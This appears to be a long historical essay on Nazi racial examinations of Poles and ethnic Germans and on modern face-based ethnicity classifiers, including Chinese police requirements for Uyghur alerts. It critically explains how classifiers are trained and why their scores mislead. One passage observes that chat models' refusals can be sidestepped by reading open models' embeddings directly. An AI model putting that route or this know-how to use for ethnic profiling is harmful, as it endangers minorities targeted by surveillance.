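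The examiners passed off the procedure as a medical check. Their instructions were to wear civilian clothes and to keep ethnic Germans from noticing that anybody was judging their race. By the end of November 1944 the SS had put more than 1,030,000 ethnic Germans through the process.

*Privilegierung und Gewalt* (Heinemann 2012) uses SS files and survivors' memories to reconstruct the two selections that Poles went through. SS men and police surrounded farms at dawn and gave families perhaps half an hour to pack no more than 30 kilograms each. Examiners in the collection camps made a first, rough selection. The people they picked went to a "race camp" in Łódź for closer inspection.

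Roman Sobkowiak, whose family lost its grocery shop near Posen in November 1941, described the inspection in his memoirs. An SS doctor first looked the family over at a cattle market. The next day Sobkowiak and his father undressed in an unfurnished room with at least twenty other naked men and waited in silence. He called the examination that followed "a kind of meat inspection". The examiners had a list of 21 traits, but he remembered them looking mainly at eyes and hair. Ethnic German women could undress before female examiners, while Polish women had to appear naked before men.

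#### Disagreements over the grades

Nobody seems to have had two examiners grade the same people independently, which would have been the simplest test of the method. Two reports from March 1940 suggest that the examiners might have disagreed. The SS officer in Posen judged 60 to 70 per cent of the Baltic Germans very well suited to settlement in the East. An examiner with a mobile commission in Kolberg, on the Baltic coast, complained that the 519 Germans from Latvia there were about the worst "material" his commission had recently seen in Pomerania. The Kolberg group was small and may have looked different. But the examiner also cited the townspeople's low opinion of the newcomers' everyday behaviour to confirm his findings, although behaviour was not one of the 21 traits.

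Ludwig Amberger, who examined Germans from northern Bukovina (now in Ukraine) in 1940, reported that some had "alien blood" and proposed deporting those people to the General Government, whatever they had done for the German cause. Examiners claimed to find "Mongolian" and "Malay" races, among others, in these settlers. Malay ancestry is implausible in the Carpathians, so the examiners' method was plainly picking up something other than descent.

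Other German offices objected to the screening. In western Poland, about two million people were in the lower two groups of the German People's List, a register for people with a claim to German nationality. The SS wanted to examine all of them and remove those with poor grades, but regional party leaders resisted because they feared unrest. When the SS took Polish workers from their jobs in 1942, labour offices protested that armaments and food production would suffer.

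Historians disagree about how much this resistance mattered. Heinemann treats "racial value" as the dominant criterion and stresses that the SS pushed its examinations through despite the war. Wolf's *Ideology and the Rationality of Domination* (2020) emphasises the massive opposition within the occupation authorities, especially to declaring most Poles racially unfit, and the struggle among officials to define the criteria. The figures support part of each view. The examiners reached a very large number of people, but Himmler's figure of a million "valuable" Poles fell to about 35,000, out of roughly 800,000 who lost their homes.

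The need for workers also influenced whom the SS took. SS officers and party officials ordered Polish housemaids of "racially valuable" appearance from the Łódź office, and when the camps could not supply enough people, the office looked for more at workplaces. From January to May 1944 it examined 1,634 people and sent 423 to Germany.

#### What a good grade was worth

Until 1941, Poles whom the examiners rejected were sent to the General Government. After that the SS usually just took their property and left them to find relatives. Those who passed became labourers on German farms and in factories. The SS promised them German wages and rations and exempted them from the "P" badge that other Polish workers had to wear. Their passports gave their nationality as "not yet clarified – German?".

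About 1,000 of their letters to the Łódź office survive. Stanisław Stanczak, a farmer who had to work in a tree nursery in Württemberg, wrote in August 1940 that his family had lost everything and that their employer fed and worked them like Polish labourers. Half the writers whose letters Heinemann analysed reported trouble with their employers. She points out that contented people had less reason to write, but even the security police feared that unsuitable employers were ruining the programme. Nichols (2016) argues in *The Hunt for Lost Blood*, a dissertation on the programme, that such everyday encounters between Germans and the newcomers helped shape how the regime classified people elsewhere in its empire.

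In May 1940 everyone in one hall of a Łódź camp refused to sign their passports. They said they did not want to become Germans under any circumstances and would rather go to the General Government. The SS put them on a train to Lüneburg, in northern Germany, and said they could sign there. Unlike petitioners to the Reich Kinship Office, who fought for a better classification, these people were trying to refuse one and were not allowed to.

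For some Poles the examination decided whether they lived. Polish forced labourers in Germany faced hanging for sexual relations with German women, and from July 1941 Himmler required a racial assessment before the execution. According to Porta Polonica's *The so-called “Germanisation” of Poles in the SS-run Hinzert concentration camp*, a man who passed was sent to a camp and could eventually be released as a "desired" addition to the population. A man who failed was hanged, usually in front of other forced labourers. The accusation could be flimsy. The police arrested Josef Krajewski, a locksmith from Warsaw, in June 1942 because he had supposedly left a local farmers' leader too little room to pass his cart, and there was also a rumour about a German woman.

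### Speed, evidence and the chance to object

| | Reich Kinship Office | Ritter's centre | Census of 1939 | SS examiners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People covered | About 160,000 rulings | About 24,000 opinions | Every household | Over a million ethnic Germans and most of the 800,000 expelled Poles |
| Main evidence | Church and civil records | Family trees, police files, measurements | The household's own answers | Appearance |
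| Time | Often months per case | Years of fieldwork | One day, then about two years of processing | Perhaps ten minutes per person |
| Chance to object | Complaint to the ministry | None for the Meinhardts before deportation | Each household gave its own answer | None outside the SS |
| Typical consequence | Loss of job, marriage or protection | Deportation | Names passed to the police and the Kinship Office | Expulsion or forced labour |

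The census was fast because people classified themselves, while the examiners in Poland saved time by asking for almost no evidence. This also made their grades difficult to dispute. A petitioner to the Reich Kinship Office could dispute a register entry, but a Pole in group IV had no document to correct. Richard Kaaserer, who led the examiners in Łódź, told a meeting in January 1941 that an examiner's verdict was an expert judgement, like a doctor's, and that no other office might change it. Only Himmler and two senior officials of the racial office could revise it. Many ethnic Germans did not know they had been examined, so they could not have complained.

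More evidence did not guarantee a chance to object, though. Ritter's staff collected far more information about each family than the SS did in Poland, but the Meinhardts still had nobody to appeal to at Hohenasperg. The Reich Kinship Office allowed objections because civil servants and courts depended on its rulings and a ministry supervised it. Ritter worked for the police, who had no interest in having his classifications reviewed.

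The harm did not depend on how closely officials examined people. In the annexed Polish territory, the SS racially examined Poles and ethnic Germans but not Jews, because it regarded Jews' "inferiority" as already settled. The Germans murdered about half a million of those Jews. Estimates of how many Sinti and Roma the regime and its allies killed across Europe range from 220,000 to 500,000. Ritter's centre wrote 24,000 opinions, so the great majority of those victims died without one.

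## 2010 to 2026: What a model can tell from a face

The SS examiners in Poland judged people by appearance alone, and nobody seems to have checked whether two of them would give the same person the same grade. A face classifier also works from appearance alone, but researchers can test it on thousands of faces and count its errors. They have published many such tests since about 2010, so the evidence about these models is much better than that about any examiner.

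### From a photograph to a label

Developers start with a large collection of face images, each with a label such as "Black" or "East Asian". A program finds the face in each image, crops it and usually rotates it until the eyes are level. A neural network, a model with millions of adjustable numbers, then converts the face into a list of numbers called an embedding. During training, an automatic procedure adjusts the network so that its answers match the labels as often as possible. Nobody decides what the numbers in the embedding stand for. DeepSeek-VL2, a Chinese image model, produces 1,152 of them per picture, and none has to represent the width of a nose or the colour of an iris.

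The last part of the network calculates a raw score for each category and usually converts the scores into shares that add up to 1. If the raw scores are *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on, the share of category *k* is

p_k = e^(s_k) / (e^(s_1) + e^(s_2) + …).

With three categories and raw scores of 2, 1 and 0, the shares are 67, 24 and 9 per cent. The face gets the first label if the operator has set the cut-off at 60 per cent, and "unknown" if the cut-off is 80 per cent.

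Only the differences between the raw scores matter in this formula. A face that fits every category badly, with raw scores of −8, −9 and −10, also gets 67 per cent for the first category. A high share therefore means only that a category fits better than the others on the list. The model also can't add a category. Many datasets sort everybody into "White", "Black", "Asian" and "Indian", and a classifier trained on them has to put a Quechua speaker from Peru into one of the four or return no answer.

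### Who wrote the labels

The labels in most large face datasets come from strangers who look at the pictures, not from the people pictured or a state register. Kärkkäinen and Joo (2019) built FairFace to counter the predominance of White faces in older collections. It contains 108,501 images, mostly from the photo site Flickr. They started from the US census categories, divided some of them, and dropped Pacific Islanders and Native Americans because they found very few examples. The final categories were White, Black, Indian, East Asian, Southeast Asian, Middle Eastern and Latino.

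Three workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, judged each face. If at least two agreed, their answer became the label. If all three disagreed, three more workers judged the face, and the researchers discarded the image if they could not agree either. The researchers then trained a model on the labels and rechecked by hand every image on which it differed from the workers. These steps made the labels more consistent, but they also made the test easier, because the dataset leaves out faces that six workers could not agree on, and such faces still occur outside it.

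Other datasets use whatever labels are available. The celebrity images in *Mitigate Bias in Face Recognition using Skewness-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2019) were labelled using nationalities from a public database and the output of Face++, a commercial face-analysis service, so one classifier's guesses helped to train others. Later users can lose track of where labels came from. *Breaking Language Barriers or Reinforcing Bias* (2025) describes FairFace's categories as "self-identified", although nobody asked the people in the pictures how they identified.

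### How far the datasets agree

Khan and Fu (2021), in *One Label, One Billion Faces*, tested whether category names mean the same thing across datasets. They took four datasets with nominally the same four categories, trained a copy of one network on each, and had every copy classify the faces in all four. Each copy was less accurate on the other datasets than on its own. The copy trained on the BFW dataset classified 90 per cent of BFW's faces correctly but averaged 72 per cent on the other three datasets. The copy trained on FairFace did best on unfamiliar datasets, averaging 81 per cent, compared with 86 per cent on FairFace itself.

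This might simply have meant that each dataset was too small to cover the variety of human faces. Khan and Fu therefore split each dataset into three parts and trained a classifier on each part. In three of the four datasets, these classifiers agreed with one another more than classifiers trained on different whole datasets did, although each used a third as many faces. Khan and Fu concluded that the datasets follow different rules for assigning race. The gain in agreement was small, however, between 3 and 9 per cent on average, so the datasets share most of their rules and differ in borderline cases.

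Khan and Fu collected pictures of people from eight ethnic groups by hand and compared the four classifiers' answers to see who is at the edges of the racial categories. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 if all classifiers always agree and 0 if they agree no more often than expected by chance.

| Ethnic group | Faces | Agreement (kappa) |
|---|---|---|
| Korean | 34 | 0.96 |
| Icelandic | 27 | 0.94 |
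| Gambian | 46 | 0.89 |
| Bengali | 47 | 0.70 |
| Ethiopian | 49 | 0.58 |
| Sardinian | 36 | 0.49 |
| Filipino | 32 | 0.47 |
| Balochi | 27 | 0.35 |

The samples are tiny, so the exact values mean little, but the range is very wide. Khan and Fu attribute it to stereotypes in the datasets. Sardinians are as European as Icelanders, but the classifiers were most likely to agree that a person was White if the person was blond, a trait Virchow had counted in German schoolchildren.

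Kärkkäinen and Joo found similar gaps when they tested their own classifier on new pictures from Twitter, news outlets and protests. It agreed with the annotators on 81.5 per cent of all faces and 93 per cent of White ones, but on only 61 per cent of Indian, 38 per cent of Southeast Asian and 25 per cent of Latino faces. They had balanced FairFace across its seven groups, so a shortage of training examples is not a good explanation. The category "Latino" covers people with European, Indigenous and African ancestors in varying proportions, so they may have no common look for a network to learn.

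### Chinese, Japanese and Korean faces

Broad categories put a billion people or more under one label. Wang, Liao and colleagues (2016), in *Do They All Look the Same*, tried to distinguish more finely between Chinese, Japanese and Korean faces. They collected profile pictures from the Twitter followers of the Chinese technology investor Kai-Fu Lee, the Japanese prime minister Shinzo Abe and the South Korean president Park Geun-hye, and kept only followers whose name or self-description was in the matching language. This left 39,883 faces, split almost evenly among the three groups. On the 3,988 they held back for testing, the best network was right 75.03 per cent of the time, compared with about 33 per cent for guessing.

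The reported human accuracy of 38.89 per cent came from a quiz website, not from people looking at the same test pictures, so it can't be used to measure how much better the network was than a human.

To find what distinguished the groups, the researchers ran 40 further classifiers over the pictures, one for each visible attribute. Japanese users were the most likely to smile and to wear a fringe, Koreans were the most likely to have black hair, and Chinese users had the bushiest eyebrows. A hairdresser can easily change most of these traits, and smiling in a profile picture is a habit. The network may also have used facial structure, but the experiment did not separate its effect from that of these traits.

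The researchers also did not know anybody's nationality. They inferred it from which celebrity a person followed and which language the person used. A Chinese-speaking follower of Lee might be from Taipei or Vancouver, particularly since Twitter is blocked in mainland China. The researchers acknowledged that followers of three celebrities could differ from the general population, but still suggested uses in criminal justice and counter-terrorism.

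### Papers on minority faces

The best-documented Chinese study of minority faces is *Facial feature discovery for ethnicity recognition* (2018), by Wang, Zhang and colleagues, including Wanquan Liu, who worked at Curtin University in Western Australia. According to IPVM's *PRC Minority Ethnicity Recognition Research Targeted Uyghurs, Breached Ethical Standards*, the team photographed 300 students aged 18 to 22 at Dalian Minzu University, a university for ethnic minorities in north-east China. There were 100 Uyghur, 100 Tibetan and 100 Korean students, all facing the camera in ideal light. The researchers then compared how well different regions of the face predicted ethnicity. The region covering the eyes, nose and mouth was the most useful, with an accuracy of 78 per cent.

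Guessing would have been right 33 per cent of the time, so the pictures did contain some information. But the sample included no Han students. The 78 per cent is the rate at which the method told three minorities apart, so it can't be used to estimate how often the method would mistake a Han passer-by for a Uyghur, which is the error that would matter most on almost any street in eastern China.

Other papers report higher scores. A table in *DeepEthnic* (2019) lists a 2017 classifier that averaged 99 per cent on Han, Uyghur and non-Chinese faces. *Skull ethnic classification by combining skull auxiliary image with deep learning* cites 90.95 per cent for Tibetan, Uyghur and Zhuang faces. These averages cannot be compared directly with the Dalian result, because each study chose its own groups and pictures. Similar research also exists outside China. In Iraq, Abdulrahman and Mustafa (2024)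 published a method for telling Kurdish men from Arab men by their faces.

#### Consent and retraction

The Dalian paper became notorious in May 2019, when Os Keyes, a graduate student in computer science, posted about it on Twitter. Yves Moreau, an engineering professor at KU Leuven in Belgium, began pressing for its retraction that year. Its publisher, Wiley, replied in November 2019 that the article was about "a specific technology, not any application of that technology", and that facial recognition research benefited from including more than white subjects. Wiley's second point is true of face recognition, which works worse on groups missing from its training data. It does not fit this paper, which found that the chosen facial regions suited ethnicity recognition and were unsuitable for recognising individuals.

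Curtin concluded in August 2021 that Liu had obtained neither informed consent nor the required ethics approval. The authors had sent Wiley an unsigned, undated consent form that did not tell students what the research was for, and an approval letter from Dalian Minzu University dated two months after they submitted the paper. Liu did not respond to parts of the investigation, resigned and moved to Sun Yat-sen University in China. Needham reported for Reuters that the Chinese government had funded the study and that the paper listed border control, customs checks and public security as promising uses of face recognition.

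Curtin asked for a retraction. Wiley instead published a note under the paper's title (2022), which removed Liu's Curtin affiliation and stated that the Dalian university had given ethics and consent approval. The journal had also issued an expression of concern. Its *Correction to “Expression of Concern”* (2024) noted that the authors dated the photographs to 2014, but images from the same collection had apparently appeared in a 2010 paper and a 2012 thesis. The authors did not explain this. As of March 2024, the paper had not been retracted and still carried the expression of concern.

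The engineering society IEEE did retract a second paper based on the same faces, because somebody had deleted the database and the authors would not say whether the students had consented. The magazine Pesquisa FAPESP reports that one genetics journal withdrew 18 articles in one month over similar doubts about research in China. According to his website, Yves Moreau has obtained 32 retractions across genetics and facial recognition.

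Editors can act on consent because they have rules about it. Moreau's objection goes further, and would apply even if everyone pictured had consented. He asked whether anybody needs models that track "groups like Tibetans and Uyghurs" at all. The best reply is that testing whether a face recognition system misidentifies Uyghurs more often than Han requires labelled Uyghur faces, though it does not require a model that assigns the label to strangers.

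### General-purpose image models

Newer image models, built to describe images or answer questions about them, learn from enormous numbers of pictures and captions. In the process, they also learn features that indicate ethnicity. *Benchmarking Foundation Models for Zero-Shot Biometric Tasks* (2025) tested about 40 such models. The researchers trained a simple classifier on each model's embeddings for pictures of 400 people and tested it on 100 different people, rotating the groups so that everyone was tested once. The best result was 95.84 per cent for four broad groups, from a version of DeepSeek-VL2.

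The weakest models scored exactly 76.00 per cent. In the dataset behind the test, 76 per cent of people have the label "Caucasian Latin", so a classifier that gave everybody this label would score 76 per cent. The smallest group, "Asian Indian", makes up 4.8 per cent. If the sample kept those proportions, a classifier that got every Indian face wrong and all the others right would score 95.2 per cent, almost as much as the winner. The best models had clearly learned something, but a model could score well overall and still fail completely on the group that somebody was looking for.

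Models score lower when asked directly. Atabuzzaman and Thomas (2026), in *Reliability Challenges in Diffusion Vision-Language Models*, showed 1,988 FairFace pictures to open models and asked them to choose among the seven categories. The best model scored 69.32 per cent and the worst just over 23 per cent, compared with 14 per cent for guessing. In tightly cropped pictures, the worst model identified no Latino or Southeast Asian faces. Two models with the same training procedure but different language components misclassified Southeast Asians differently. One classed 84 per cent of them as East Asian, while the other classed many as Indian or White. The test did not include the strongest commercial models, which may well do better.

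| Study | Categories | Source of labels | Best score | Score from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Liao and colleagues, 2016 | 3 | Celebrity followed and language | 75% | About 33% |
| Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2018 | 3 | Students' ethnic group | 78% | 33% |
| *Benchmarking Foundation Models*, 2025 | 4 | Three annotators' majority | 96% | 76% |
| Atabuzzaman and Thomas, 2026 | 7 | Crowd workers | 69% | 14% |

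#### What the makers allow

Kärkkäinen and Joo wrote in 2019 that most commercial services had already stopped offering a race classifier, after incidents such as Google Photos labelling Black people as gorillas. Users can instead ask a chat model about a picture, but models differ greatly in how often they answer. *VISTA* (2026) gives refusal rates for questions about people in photographs. Microsoft's Phi-3.5-Vision refused for 65 per cent of Asian faces and 49 per cent of Middle Eastern ones, Alibaba's Qwen2-VL for between 35 and 51 per cent depending on the group, and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini for less than 2 per cent of any group.

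Refusals are also inconsistent. *Physiognomy Revisited* (2026) asked GPT and Gemini models to alter portraits to fit sensitive attributes, making each request five times. GPT refused more often than Gemini, but sometimes carried out a request it had just refused. *FairLens* (Khazaie, Radwan and Raza, 2026) found that image models routinely inferred a person's profession, or whether the person was a threat, from the face, when the right answer was that the picture could not show it.

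A refusal only affects people who use the chat. Anyone who has downloaded an open model can avoid refusals by reading its embeddings directly, as the 2025 benchmark did, so the makers' rules are a weak barrier for open models.

### Why test scores run high

A score from a published test usually overstates what a camera in the street would achieve, for several reasons.

Hair and expression helped to separate the groups in the Twitter study, though both can change from one photograph to the next. Clothing and surroundings also help. When Atabuzzaman and Thomas left some background around the face instead of cropping tightly, one model gained 10 percentage points and another 14. The second model gained 24 points for East Asian faces, none of which came from the face. Annotators use background too. As Khan and Fu point out, people use signs of education or status when they judge race, so some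 labels depend on things a tightly cropped picture doesn't show.

Differences in light and equipment can also produce a misleadingly high score. If a developer took all the Uyghur pictures from cameras in Kashgar, in Xinjiang, and all the Han pictures from cameras in Shanghai, a network could score very well by learning to distinguish two kinds of lens or daylight. It would then label a Han tourist in Kashgar "Uyghur". Lighting everyone evenly, as in Dalian, avoids this error, but the score then applies only to people who stand still in a studio.

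Test images can also resemble the training images too closely. BFW contains 20,000 pictures of only 800 people. If pictures of one woman are in both the training and the test set, the network can recognise her and repeat her label even if it has learned nothing about her group. Khan and Fu suspected that repeated pictures of the same people helped to explain BFW's high score on its own faces. The 2025 benchmark used different people for training and testing, but its faces came from a well-known celebrity collection, and the web pictures originally used to train the image models may have included some of those celebrities.

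The best check on a classifier is to test it on faces from an entirely different source, where scores often fall sharply. Kärkkäinen and Joo trained one classifier on LFWA+, a collection of newspaper photographs. It correctly classified 87 per cent of the faces labelled non-White in LFWA+, but 38 per cent of those in another collection.

### One per cent of a city

Even if a model were as accurate in the street as in tests, the base rate would still be a problem, as the Hikvision example showed. In a city of 1,000,000 people, 10,000 of whom belong to the minority, a system that is right for 90 per cent of each group wrongly flags 99,000 people.

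| Share of minority found | Share of others wrongly flagged | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 30% | 7,000 | 297,000 | 2% |
| 90% | 10% | 9,000 | 99,000 | 8% |
| 99% | 1% | 9,900 | 9,900 | 50% |

The 99 per cent in the last row is the average that *DeepEthnic* lists for the Han and Uyghur classifier. Even if that figure held for Han and Uyghur faces alike, and outside the laboratory, half the flags would be wrong.

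The error rates published in the Twitter study allow a more realistic calculation. The network labelled 72.8 per cent of Japanese faces "Japanese", along with 11.9 per cent of Chinese faces. The test set had equal numbers of all three nationalities, so about 74 per cent of the faces with that label really were Japanese. In a city with 990,000 Chinese and 10,000 Japanese residents, the same network would label 7,280 Japanese people and some 117,400 Chinese people "Japanese", so only 6 per cent of the people with that label would be Japanese.

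Raising the cut-off reduces wrong flags but misses more of the minority. For the system to find 90 per cent of the minority and have half its flags be right, it could wrongly flag only about one in 110 other residents. None of the experiments on minority faces described here measured an error rate that low on ordinary street images.

The wrong flags would probably also fall unevenly on the majority. In two datasets with many pictures of each person, Khan and Fu found that the classifiers' disagreements were concentrated on particular people. The classifiers gave some people the same label in nearly every picture and repeatedly gave others conflicting labels. If classifiers on police cameras behave similarly, many of the 99,000 would be the same residents every day, stopped or recorded repeatedly because they resemble people whom somebody labeled as minority in the training data.

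## 2017 to 2026: Ethnicity labels in police camera systems

Chinese police were asking for cameras that could pick out Uyghurs in the street before the Dalian team reported 78 per cent accuracy on students in a studio. The state had ethnicity on file, so police did not need to guess it for anyone they could identify.

### The register

When the People's Republic of China held its first census in 1953, people could give any name for their ethnic group, and they gave more than 400. The government then sent linguists, ethnologists and officials into the provinces to decide which names stood for separate peoples. It had recognised most of today's minorities by the mid-1960s and added the last, the Jino of Yunnan, in 1979. The official list has had 56 groups since then, including the Han.

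Parents register a newborn under the ethnicity of one of them, and the police later print that entry on the child's identity card, next to the name, sex and date of birth. People can change it only while they are young and in narrow circumstances, usually to the other parent's group.

A label based on appearance therefore gives police new information only if they cannot match the face to a name, for instance because a visitor is not in the local database. It can also save work, since an officer can search footage for Uyghurs without identifying everyone in it.

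The case of Vera Zhou, a student at the University of Washington, shows that a record can reveal much more than a face. In the summer of 2019, according to ChinaFile's *‘Because There Were Cameras, I Didn’t Ask Any Questions’* (2020), she scanned her identity card at a shopping mall and looked into the camera. An alarm sounded and guards pulled her aside. She then remembered that outside her own police precinct she was supposed to say she had forgotten her card and act like a wealthy Han student, which could work only if people could not tell from her face that she was not Han.

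Dahua, China's second-largest camera maker, recorded in a March 2019 test report that its warning for "non-local Uyghurs" had passed testing, according to Biometric Update's *Investigation reveals Dahua biometric systems sent ethnicity warnings to Chinese police*. Since a camera cannot detect where somebody lives, the software presumably compared each face with a list of residents and raised the warning when a face that looked Uyghur was not on it.

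### Requirements, tests and sales

Most of the evidence about these functions comes from documents, which don't all prove the same thing. A police force can require a function that no supplier delivers, or a buyer can never switch on a function it has bought.

| Document | Date | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Draft police guidelines | 2017 | Officials considered requiring the function |
| Huawei and Megvii report | January 2018 | The companies tested it |
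| Twelve tenders | January 2018 to October 2019 | Buyers required it |
| Patent filings | 2016 to 2019 | Companies described it |
| Dahua test report | March 2019 | The company tested it |
| New York Times report | April 2019 | Police used it |
| Hikvision camera page | April to November 2019 | The company offered it for sale |
| Hainan contract | December 2022 | A county bought it |

#### Police standards

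The draft guidelines came from the Ministry of Public Security, which oversees the police. Healy reports that they listed "Ethnicity recognition: (Uyghur/Non-Uyghur)" under "face attribute recognition". The 70 per cent accuracy threshold comes from the same draft. IPVM never found a final version, so the draft shows what the ministry was considering in 2017 but not what it later required.

The ministry did issue a related standard that year, GA/T 1400.3. It calls for face recognition systems to record "personal attributes" that include ethnicity and skin colour, but names no ethnic group. According to Techdirt's *China Pushing Explicitly-Biased Facial Recognition Standards*, the police standards mention ethnicity only in reference to the 56 official groups. They are therefore weaker evidence of classification by appearance, because police could copy a person's ethnicity from the identity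 register instead of inferring it from a face.

A 2020 local standard is harder to explain in that way because it specifies a score from 0 to 100 for how likely a person is to belong to a particular ethnic group, and an entry copied from a register would not need one. Healy calls it a Xinjiang standard, but its code, DB4403, belongs to Shenzhen, a city on the border with Hong Kong.

Officially these requirements are only "recommended", but a supplier of the standards told IPVM that buyers should treat them as mandatory. In *China found using surveillance firms to help write ethnic-tracking specs*, Asher-Schapiro mentions a small housing project in Beijing whose November 2020 tender required cameras to meet one of them. But Greg Walton, a researcher at the Canadian think tank SecDev who studies live police databases, told Asher-Schapiro that many of the databases already had fields for race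 and skin colour, which were not always filled in. He thought the standards showed what the government hoped to collect.

Biometric Update reports that Uniview, Dahua and Hikvision helped write GA/T 1400.3. Dahua said it had no part in the database section that mentions ethnic groups. Hikvision replied that it respected human rights and did not oversee the operation of its products.

#### Twelve tenders

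The tenders are more explicit than the standards. IPVM found 12 projects, none in Xinjiang, whose buyers required software that could recognise Uyghurs. The projects ranged from Gansu in the north-west to Fujian on the south-east coast. Most of the buyers were police, but they also included a court in Yulin, Guangxi, and an Armed Police unit in Qingdao. The provincial police in Gansu asked for "automatic labeling" of faces by age, gender and "ethnicity (Han and Uyghur)". A project in Suqian, near the east coast, required software to analyse the age, ethnicity and gender of passers-by, and whether they wore glasses or were Uyghurs.

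The locations fit the idea that police wanted to notice strangers. China's 2020 census counted about 11.8 million Uyghurs, but only about 150,000 lived outside Xinjiang, or roughly one in 9,000 residents there. At that rate, a system that correctly classified 90 per cent of Uyghurs and 90 per cent of everyone else would flag about a thousand other people for every Uyghur it found.

IPVM could not establish which companies supplied the software, or whether anyone delivered it. A year later it wrote that it had identified a dozen police departments "deploying" the technology. The tenders show only what the buyers asked for, so they are not evidence of deployment.

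#### Huawei and Megvii

Huawei is China's largest technology company, and Megvii is one of the country's main suppliers of face recognition. IPVM's *Huawei / Megvii Uyghur Alarms* (2020) describes a report of 8 January 2018 on whether their products worked together. Huawei supplied the cameras, servers and cloud platform, and Megvii supplied the software. The testers checked dozens of "basic functions", including a "Uyghur alert", which they marked as passed. The report was labelled "confidential", but IPVM found it on Huawei's website through a Google search.

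A pass in such a test means the alert worked on Huawei's equipment, but does not show how often the alert was right. Huawei said the report was "simply a test" with no real-world application, and deleted it. Megvii said it did not design its products to target or label ethnic groups, but would not discuss the document on the record. China's foreign ministry called the story "purely slander". The French footballer Antoine Griezmann ended his sponsorship deal with Huawei, and the company's communications chief in Denmark resigned.

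#### Dahua

The fullest set of documents concerns Dahua. Papers from December 2019 and March 2020 describe "real-time Uyghur warnings" in Heart of City, its software for police. A camera that classed a face as Uyghur could automatically send a report to the police. *Major camera company can sort people by race* (Los Angeles Times, 2021) adds that the warnings needed special equipment, and that another police tool had a category for "Uighurs with hidden terrorist inclinations". That category must have drawn on other information about people, because a camera cannot detect inclinations from a face.

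In November 2020 the engineer Serge Bazanski found a code for Uyghurs in software that Dahua had published for developers. Dahua removed the software and said it did not sell products with an "ethnicity-focused recognition function". Biometric Update reports that by October 2022 Dahua had admitted that its marketing language about Uyghurs was authentic, called it an error in its documentation and thanked IPVM for pointing it out.

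These documents do not prove that the warnings ever reached a police station. Biometric Update wrote that Dahua's systems "sent" them, but the Los Angeles Times, which had seen the same documents, wrote that it was unclear whether anybody had deployed the features. The newspaper's caution seems right, because the documents describe what the software could do.

The evidence is better for a related function outside China. Daniel Lewkovitz, who runs an Australian security company, found a filter for race in Dahua's consumer software while using it on his own computer to search footage for the police. Dahua's published code for this feature had values for "yellow", "black" and "white". The filter had no option for Uyghurs.

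#### Hikvision

Hikvision showed a function that marked people as "ethnic minority" at a conference in China in 2018. Its web page for a camera that distinguished Uyghurs from Han was online by April 2019. That month, according to IPVM, Hikvision disclosed that it had recently commissioned an internal human rights review. It deleted the page in November, after IPVM asked about it.

The page advertised the same 90 per cent for every attribute it listed, from caps to ethnicity. Caps are far easier to recognise than ethnicity, so the figure looks more like a sales specification than a test result.

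In June 2020 Hikvision told the Danish newspaper Politiken that its recognition function had not focused on "any single ethnic group" and that a firmware update had removed it. IPVM pointed out that the deleted page had named Uyghurs, and that the statement might refer only to the older "ethnic minority" function. The Hainan contract, which came two and a half years later, is hard to reconcile with the company's assurance that its current products no longer had the feature.

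Hikvision also deleted the job advertisements for image labellers at the Armed Police camp in Urumqi and denied having a research institute in Xinjiang. According to Healy, applicants had to be Han, though nobody has shown that the workers labelled faces by ethnicity.

#### Patents and withdrawals

BBC News' *Huawei patent mentions use of Uighur-spotting tech* reported several patent filings that IPVM had found, and asked the companies about them.

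| Company | Filed | What the patent describes | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei, with the Chinese Academy of Sciences | July 2018 | Recognising pedestrians' attributes, including "race (Han, Uighur)" | The reference should not have been there; Huawei would ask to delete it |
| Megvii | June 2019 | Correcting wrongly labelled faces, with "Han", "Uighur", "non-Han", "non-Uighur" and "unknown" as possible classes | The wording was open to misunderstanding; Megvii would withdraw the application |
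| SenseTime | July 2019 | Searching footage for "a middle-aged Uighur with sunglasses and a beard" | The references were "regrettable" and predated its ethics code |
| Alibaba | 2016 | Sorting images by race or ethnicity, without naming Uyghurs | It would not permit targeting of ethnic groups |
| Baidu | 2019 | Recognising ethnicity as an attribute, without naming Uyghurs | The text was only an example |

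A patent filing is weak evidence of a product, because companies file for many ideas they never build, but the companies' replies can be compared with other documents. Megvii told the BBC that it had not developed "racial- or ethnic-labelling solutions", although its software had passed a test for such labelling in January 2018. Alibaba said that it had never intended its technology for targeting ethnic groups. Yet Healy found a guide to Alibaba's cloud service for screening online pictures and videos for banned content, and one of the questions about a face was whether it was Uyghur.

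The cloud company Kingsoft had a similar guide, in which the software rated a sample face Uyghur with 48.7 per cent confidence. If the only options were "Uyghur" and "non-Uyghur", that score means the software rated the face slightly more likely to be non-Uyghur.

### Evidence of use

The main evidence that police ran such software is a New York Times report of April 2019, summarised by Hong Kong Free Press (2019). The report found that police were using the technology in wealthy eastern cities such as Hangzhou and Wenzhou. Police in one city in central China had checked whether residents were Uyghurs 500,000 times in a month, or nearly 17,000 times a day, which is far more than a trial would need.

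The count does not show how many people the software flagged, how many of them were Uyghurs or what officers did next. If the software wrongly flagged one person in ten, it would have produced close to 50,000 false flags in the city that month. Police could not have followed up on that many. They may have ignored the alerts or stored the labels to search later. Storing them would fit the Times's description of searchable records.

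It is uncertain how common such use became. In 2021, experts told Asher-Schapiro it was unclear to what extent ethnic face recognition was fully operational in China. ChinaFile's *State of Surveillance* (2020), an analysis of about 76,000 procurement notices from 2004 to May 2020, concluded that the coordination of China's cameras was "partial at best" and their effectiveness uncertain.

Police interest continued, however. Radio Free Asia's *In China, AI cameras alert police when a banner is unfurled* describes a project in Shanghai's Songjiang district to automatically track groups including Uyghurs, foreign journalists, university staff, suspected criminals and families with abnormal electricity consumption. The police awarded the contract to a Shanghai company and removed the notice after IPVM publicised it in May 2023. A person's face doesn't show whether they belong to most of these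 groups, so the system had to rely on records for them, and it may have identified Uyghurs by their recorded ethnicity too.

### Xinjiang's police platform

In Xinjiang, where nearly half the population is Uyghur, a label for looking Uyghur would not narrow a search much. Police there use a data system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which singles out individuals by combining records with observed behaviour. In 2019 Human Rights Watch published an analysis of the phone app officials use to work with the system. Its researchers had reverse engineered the app to find out what data it collected and what it did with them.

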